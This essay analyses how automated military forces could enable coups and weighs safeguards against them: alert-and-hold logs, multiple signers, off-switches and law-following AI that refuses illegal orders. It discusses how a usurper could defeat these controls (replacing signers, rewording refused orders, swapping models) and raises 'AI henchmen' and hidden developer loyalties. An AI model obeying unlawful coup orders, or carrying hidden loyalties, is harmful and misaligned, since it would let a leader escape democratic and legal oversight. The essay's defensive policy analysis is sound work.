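The prospect of a court later reviewing the record can restrain a leader only if he expects the court to survive. Suppose a president is considering two unlawful orders to automated forces, one to bomb a village abroad and another to surround parliament and detain the opposition on the eve of a vote to remove him. Judges and legislators would still be in office after the bombing, and some of them could ask for the record, but after a coup attempt they could do so only if it had failed.

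The deterrence model therefore needs another term for a coup, the president's own estimate of his chance of success, p. He enjoys the gain only if the coup succeeds and risks the penalty only if it fails, so he holds back if:

p × gain < (1 − p) × penalty × chance of punishment after a failure

Suppose the gain is 5 and the penalty 10. Most people would know who had led a failed coup, so the chance of punishment might be 90% without a log and 99% with a perfect one.

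| President's estimate of success | Expected gain | Expected penalty, no log | Expected penalty, perfect log |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 4.75 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 4.00 | 1.80 | 1.98 |
| 60% | 3.00 | 3.60 | 3.96 |

With or without the log, he goes ahead if he puts his chance of success at 80% and holds back if he puts it at 60%. The log changes his decision only if his estimate is between about 64% and 66%. Anything that lowers his chance of success has a much larger effect.

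A record might still deter the people who help a president seize power, because it could identify a technician who changed the drones' settings and might otherwise go unnoticed if the coup failed. Courts can also sometimes punish a coup years later, as South Korea's did when they convicted Chun Doo-hwan in 1996, 17 years after his mutiny. However, a president who expects to stay in power that long may accept the risk.

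### Coups without soldiers

Usurpers have always needed soldiers, but Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that automated forces could remove this obstacle, because a leader could have machines that obey only him. He would not need the whole army, since a few battalions have been enough in past coups. The machines could also serve in a coup even if nobody designed them for one. In one scenario, officials hurriedly buy robot soldiers during a crisis and train them to follow both the law and the head of state, without deciding which takes priority when the two conflict.

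The report proposes several rules for military AI:

- AI systems refuse orders that break the law.
- Nobody commands enough machines to stage a coup. Either different officers control small groups, or large groups act only when several people approve, possibly with a court able to veto unlawful orders.
- Several independent AI developers supply the systems, so that hidden loyalties planted by one of them cannot capture the whole force.
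- People hold a remote off-switch that does not depend on a neural network's judgement.
- More speculatively, fully autonomous weapons never fire on the country's own citizens.

Forethought also wants AI developers to supplement refusals and live monitoring by logging how people use their systems and reviewing the logs later. Some misuse looks innocent in a single session and becomes apparent only over many. This is the strongest case for later review, because preparing a coup can take months, and the reviewers still have their jobs during that time.

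### Would modest obstacles be enough?

The report concedes that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards. But it argues that many potential usurpers may be opportunists who would act only if seizing power were easy, so even removable obstacles might prevent most attempts.

Historical evidence only partly supports this claim. The political scientists Powell and Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half failed. Many plotters were therefore willing to act without a safe opportunity. In *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), Erica De Bruin found that coups failed more often in countries that divided their forces into rival bodies, but that creating a new rival body made an attempt more likely in the following year. Those coups were mostly against rulers, and a ruler extending his own power may be more cautious than those plotters were.

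Some usurpers are also persistent. Hugo Chávez led a failed coup in Venezuela in 1992, spent two years in prison and won the presidency in 1998. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson, who co-wrote the report, calls Venezuela the best example of an elected government becoming authoritarian step by step. President Yoon of South Korea also planned ahead, if the courts are right that he sent drones into North Korea to create a pretext for martial law. Yet delays of an hour or two helped to defeat him. There is therefore better evidence that obstacles make coups fail than that they deter people from trying.

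Obstacles to a coup help partly by giving people time to learn what is happening. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, in which Naunihal Singh argues that a military coup succeeds by convincing each unit that the others have already joined. Plotters seize a radio station and announce victory, and people believe them because no one contradicts the announcement. Davidson thinks 10% of an automated force could be enough if it were loyal to the plotters and the other 90% did nothing. If a trustworthy record reached the remaining commanders in time, they could see that nine units in ten had received no orders to join the coup.

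### An alert and a hold

Suppose the president orders Drone Company B to surround parliament from a base 20 kilometres away. At 100 kilometres an hour, the drones would arrive in 12 minutes. A record that could affect the outcome would have to work like this:

1. Headquarters' software compares the order with a short list of alert classes and finds that it sends armed drones into the capital.
2. The software sends the order to five outside holders in different places, including one abroad.
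3. Each holder's computer checks the signature, returns a signed receipt and calls a person on duty.
4. The drones stay on the ground until they have receipts from three holders and a fixed waiting period has passed.

The waiting period is necessary because the receipts might arrive in two seconds, before anyone had read the alert. In Seoul, lawmakers took about two and a half hours to vote against martial law, so a one-hour wait would have been too short. The drones themselves have to enforce the wait, because the president could order headquarters to skip it.

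Current proposals would notify legislatures much more slowly. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a government tell an oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an autonomous cyber weapon. That deadline suits a foreign operation, but a coup could remove the committee before it is notified. The paper also cites a distinction between "police-patrol" oversight, in which legislators go looking for wrongdoing, and less demanding "fire-alarm" oversight, in which they respond to a warning. A coup requires fire-alarm oversight because legislators looking for wrongdoing would not reach the base within 12 minutes.

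Alert classes should be defined by facts that a machine can check. Domestic deployment is the easiest to check, since the software only has to compare a position with a map. An order to detain legislators may be worded as "secure the building", so the alert list should name protected people and places. The most important class is changes to who may command, because a careful usurper would make them first. This class should cover new credentials, looser approval rules, replacement of the AI model that interprets orders, and any edit to the alert list.

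The Autonomous Warfare Command planned in the United States shows why this class matters. Vincent reports that its approved mission is mainly to build and sustain unmanned forces. That leaves open how many armed drones one officer could direct in combat. If the defense secretary later signed a memo giving the commander authority to direct armed drones in combat, that change should trigger an alert, just as an order to fly over Washington would.

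### False alarms, secrecy and real attacks

If floods, training flights and officers' new postings produced 30 alerts a month, and someone attempted a coup once in 20 years, the people on duty would receive 7,200 alerts in that time, only one of them real. They would soon acknowledge alerts without reading them. To reduce the number, the force could let unarmed drones fly without an alert and report ordinary postings in a weekly list. A posting would still trigger an alert if it gave one person control of more than, say, 10% of the armed drones. If two alerts a month remained, the total over 20 years would fall to 480. Exempting exercises would be a mistake, because some soldiers in Turkey's failed coup of 2016 said their officers had told them it was an exercise.

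Secrecy is a smaller problem for deployment alerts than for the full command record, because orders for foreign operations would not trigger an alert. But a leaked alert could ruin a domestic raid on kidnappers. The alert could list the issuer, the district and the number of drones, and keep the address encrypted until two key holders agreed to open it.

A foreign attack is the hardest case, because defenders can't wait an hour to shoot down a missile over the capital. The rule could exempt fire at aircraft and missiles, since that would be of little use in detaining a parliament. It could also exempt a strip along the border, so that drones could respond to an invasion immediately. South Korea's strip would have to be narrow to exclude Seoul, which is only about 50 kilometres from the North.

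Jamming poses the same dilemma here as it does for logging receipts, but a president could also cut the links to the holders himself if the drones were allowed to act without them. For armed operations inside the country, it is safer to ground the drones and send human soldiers, who would already handle domestic uprisings under a rule that Forethought tentatively proposes.

### Who gets the alert, and what they can do

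Few existing bodies could lawfully receive such an alert. Malik and colleagues examined oversight committees in Britain, the United States, India, Germany, France and Australia, and concluded that at most one could legally receive the notice they propose. Laws that give committees access to secrets often exclude particular operations still under way. A legislature would therefore have to pass a law creating the right to receive an alert, and should include opposition leaders among the recipients.

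Recipients of the alert also need some power to act on it. South Korea's lawmakers could vote to end martial law, but a vote alone would not stop drones. The machines would have to accept a stop order signed by parliament or a judge, or the recipients would need access to the off-switch. Otherwise, legislators could do little with the alert except evacuate the building.

A power to stop the machines is dangerous too, since a bribed judge could halt a force in wartime. A stop order could therefore require the agreement of two institutions, apply only to machines on home soil outside the border strip, and expire after 24 hours unless a full court renewed it. The alert should also go to other military commanders, who might otherwise believe a false announcement that the whole force had joined the coup.

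### Several signers and machines that refuse

Requiring several signatures can prevent a coup order from taking effect. Suppose 30% of senior officers would approve one, each deciding independently. If the rule names three posts, the chance that all three officers would approve is 2.7%. If the president can choose any three signers from 20 officers, the chance that at least three would approve is 96%, although he would have to find them without alarming the rest. Even with named posts, he could replace the three officers with loyal ones, which is another reason to raise an alert when the signers change.

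Another way to prevent a coup is to train the machines to refuse to take part. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI agents in government should rigorously obey core parts of constitutional and criminal law. It contrasts such agents with "AI henchmen", which obey the law only when breaking it would get their principal into trouble. A human official fears going to prison himself, but an AI henchman has no reason to obey the law if its principal expects to control the courts.

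The point is especially relevant in the United States, where the Supreme Court has given presidents broad immunity for official acts. Just Security's *Military Law Despite Presidential Immunity* argues that the ruling left service members and other federal employees to check an unrestrained commander-in-chief. The legal-affairs site Lawfare considers a hypothetical from Justice Sotomayor's dissent, in which a president orders Navy SEALs to kill a political rival. The SEALs would have a duty to refuse and could face punishment if they obeyed, but nobody can meaningfully punish an AI agent.

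AI systems should refuse illegal methods as well as illegal orders. Herbosch, Latsonas and colleagues, in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, define a law-following system as one that refuses both illegal orders and illegal ways of carrying out lawful ones. For example, an instruction to "restore order in the chamber" might be lawful, but dragging legislators out to achieve it would not be.

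Training is still a weaker barrier than a rule that the drone's hardware enforces. In a constitutional crisis, authorities may disagree about what the law is, and Forethought expects leaders to use AI to write persuasive legal justifications. A company that built in refusals against the government's wishes might also lose its government contracts. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI* (2026), the White House's June memorandum orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products.

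### Should a machine judge its orders?

Critics of military resistance to presidents argue that it takes power from elected officials. Another article in Lawfare gives the example of Turkey, where the army saw itself as the guardian of secular democracy and staged repeated coups. According to the article, the US Constitution gives command to the president to secure unity of command and civilian supremacy. War on the Rocks, a national-security site, published a warning that Congress weakens civilian control and encourages presidents to overreach if it leaves the military to block unconstitutional wars. Using machines to judge whether orders are legal could have the same effect, and voters could not remove the people who trained them.

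Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson for AXRP, raises a different worry, that machines might enforce the law too well. The American colonies broke away from Britain illegally, and an automated army enforcing existing law might have stopped them. A third objection, which Holland Michel makes in *Autonomous Refusal in Lethal Weapons*, is that a commander whom the machine prevents from breaking the law has not chosen to follow it.

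The best reply is that elected legislators can write the rules. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved* says the authority to set limits on national-security AI belongs with Congress. A president who orders machines to detain legislators is also defying elected leaders. Opinio Juris' *Reforming Military Obedience* (2026) goes further, arguing that the present duty of obedience threatens democracy and the rule of law.

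The comparison with Turkey is also weak because its generals seized power, whereas a machine that refuses an order stays where it is. But staying put is not neutral if a loyal 10% of the force is already moving. A good rule would therefore limit refusal to acts such as detaining legislators or closing a court, and make it temporary. The order would go to named judges, and the machines would obey their decision. People would still decide the most disputed questions, and legislators could still change the law. This rule does not resolve Holland Michel's point about the commander, but protecting a parliament matters more than preserving a president's opportunity to choose well.

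### What the log adds

If several people must sign an order and the machines can refuse it, the log makes known any refusal by a person or a machine. When a machine refuses without telling anyone, the president can reword the order or try another model. If each refusal goes to the outside holders, they might see 40 versions of the same order in one evening, or learn that an officer declined to sign at 21:00 and lost his post at 21:30. The refused orders would also be evidence of what the president intended, even though no one carried them out.

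Without those safeguards, a log with alerts and holds can still gain an hour or two if the drones enforce the hold and someone who can stop them responds to the alert. A log that people read only later would do almost nothing that night. If the coup succeeded, a copy of the log kept abroad might help other governments decide whether to recognise the new ruler, or help a court try him decades later.
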